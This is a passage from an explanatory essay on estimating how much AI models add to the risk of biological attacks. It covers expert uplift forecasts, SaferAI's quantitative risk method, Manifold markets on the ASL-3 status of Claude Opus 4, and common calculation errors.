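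Murray and colleagues gave the experts a starting figure of 25% for a group without a model. The experts raised it to 30–35% for the models of the time, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. In this small pilot, only seven experts answered every question, they disagreed widely, and Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question.

Murray and colleagues told the experts in this exercise what the model could do, and asked them to assume that the attacker could use it, either by getting past its safeguards or by having its weights. This is a sensible way to study one step. But anyone who applies the experts' numbers to a model with inconclusive test results also has to account for the chance that the model has the ability and the chance that the attacker gets access to it.

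For example, suppose a model has a one-in-three chance of having the ability, the group has an even chance of getting access, and full help would raise the group's chance of success from 25% to 55%. The model then adds a sixth of those 30 points, or 5 points, which brings the group's chance of success to 30%.

A fuller method from SaferAI separates the risk without AI from the risk AI adds. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start with attacks that use little or no AI. They estimate how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely each stage is to succeed, and how much damage results. They then ask experts how AI models' test scores should change those estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to cyberattacks.

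Experts using this method give each estimate as a most likely value with a range around it, and a computer simulation combines the ranges. If they are unsure what a test score means, they can widen the range without having to decide whether the model "has" the capability. But two models with the same top score on a saturated test would get the same estimate, even if one were much more dangerous.

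Murray, Barrett and colleagues quote a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probability that the capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that the misuse causes harm. If an inconclusive test fails to rule out the capability, the first probability might be one-third instead of 1. The formula covers only harm that comes through the capability, so the total risk also includes harm that would have happened anyway.

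### The bets on ASL-3

A modeller who sets the chance of a capability to 100% because tests could not rule it out skips the step of weighting the harm by that chance. Users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, argued about almost exactly this step when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Mowshowitz created the Manifold market *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*. It took its definition from Anthropic's first policy, under which ASL-3 included systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines. Mowshowitz resolved the market to yes on May 23, after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. One trader had objected that the question was about a model's capabilities, not the company's safety measures, and quoted Anthropic's statement that it had not determined whether Opus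 4 passed the ASL-3 threshold. Mowshowitz replied that having to deploy the precautions makes a model ASL-3, because "that's how actual danger works!"

This reply has some merit, because the market's definition was about *risk*, and a chance of a dangerous capability is a risk. In the worked example, a one-in-three chance of the capability raises the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.3% to 0.7%, which most people would call a substantial increase. But a developer might reasonably add the precautions at a 2% chance of the capability, which would raise the annual probability to only about 0.32%.

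The creators of two similar markets reacted differently to the same news. Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required Anthropic to say so "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". Its creator planned to settle it as a yes, but decided to wait after a trader pointed out the same sentence about Opus 4. The creator of a third Manifold market, about the first model that Anthropic finds to qualify for ASL-3, also thought that Opus 4 did not count yet.

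In November 2025 the third creator planned to count a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, and quoted Anthropic's statement that it had "determined ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate." That statement is also about safeguards, although the creator thought Opus 4.5 qualified much more clearly than earlier models.

The first market's yes resolution reflects a judgement about precautions and risk. Forecasters often treat settled markets as a record of what happened, but anyone using these markets to learn whether a 2025 model had the capability would have to read the rules and comments.

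### Other errors in the calculation

Forecasts for one threshold don't apply to another. A modeller might wrongly apply a figure about novices to a model for which the developer could not rule out CB-2, which is about expert teams and novel weapons. Righetti's estimates suggest how much this could matter. Expected deaths were 14,000 a year if AI helped novices in the laboratory and with planning, and 50,000 if it could also help people identify viruses that could cause an epidemic.

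Leaving out safeguards can matter even more. In the 2025 survey, protective measures lowered the median expert's forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing almost all of the added risk. A developer can't attribute that whole reduction to its own safeguards, because a filter on its model doesn't reduce the risk from a rival's unprotected model. The measures in the survey also included a legal requirement for DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, and a rule that the weights of the most advanced models stay private.

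Reports can also overstate AI's effect by attributing the total risk to it. "AI creates a 1.5% chance of an epidemic each year" misreports the survey's result, because the median expert expected a 0.3% chance anyway and AI adds only the other 1.2 points. The forecasts also concern AI in general rather than any one release. A new model may add very little risk if attackers can already get the same help from another company's model.

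These errors multiply. Someone who assumes that AI definitely enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, ignores safeguards, and doesn't subtract the baseline risk would report an added risk of 1.25% a year. If the chance that AI has this capability is one in three, and we account for safeguards and subtract the baseline, the added risk is about 0.03 percentage points a year, nearly 40 times less.

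A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by discounting the risk twice, for example by lowering the 0.7% because an attacker would still need to get hold of a virus. The forecasts already allow for the difficulty of getting materials, as well as for how few people want to cause an epidemic and how often laboratory work fails.
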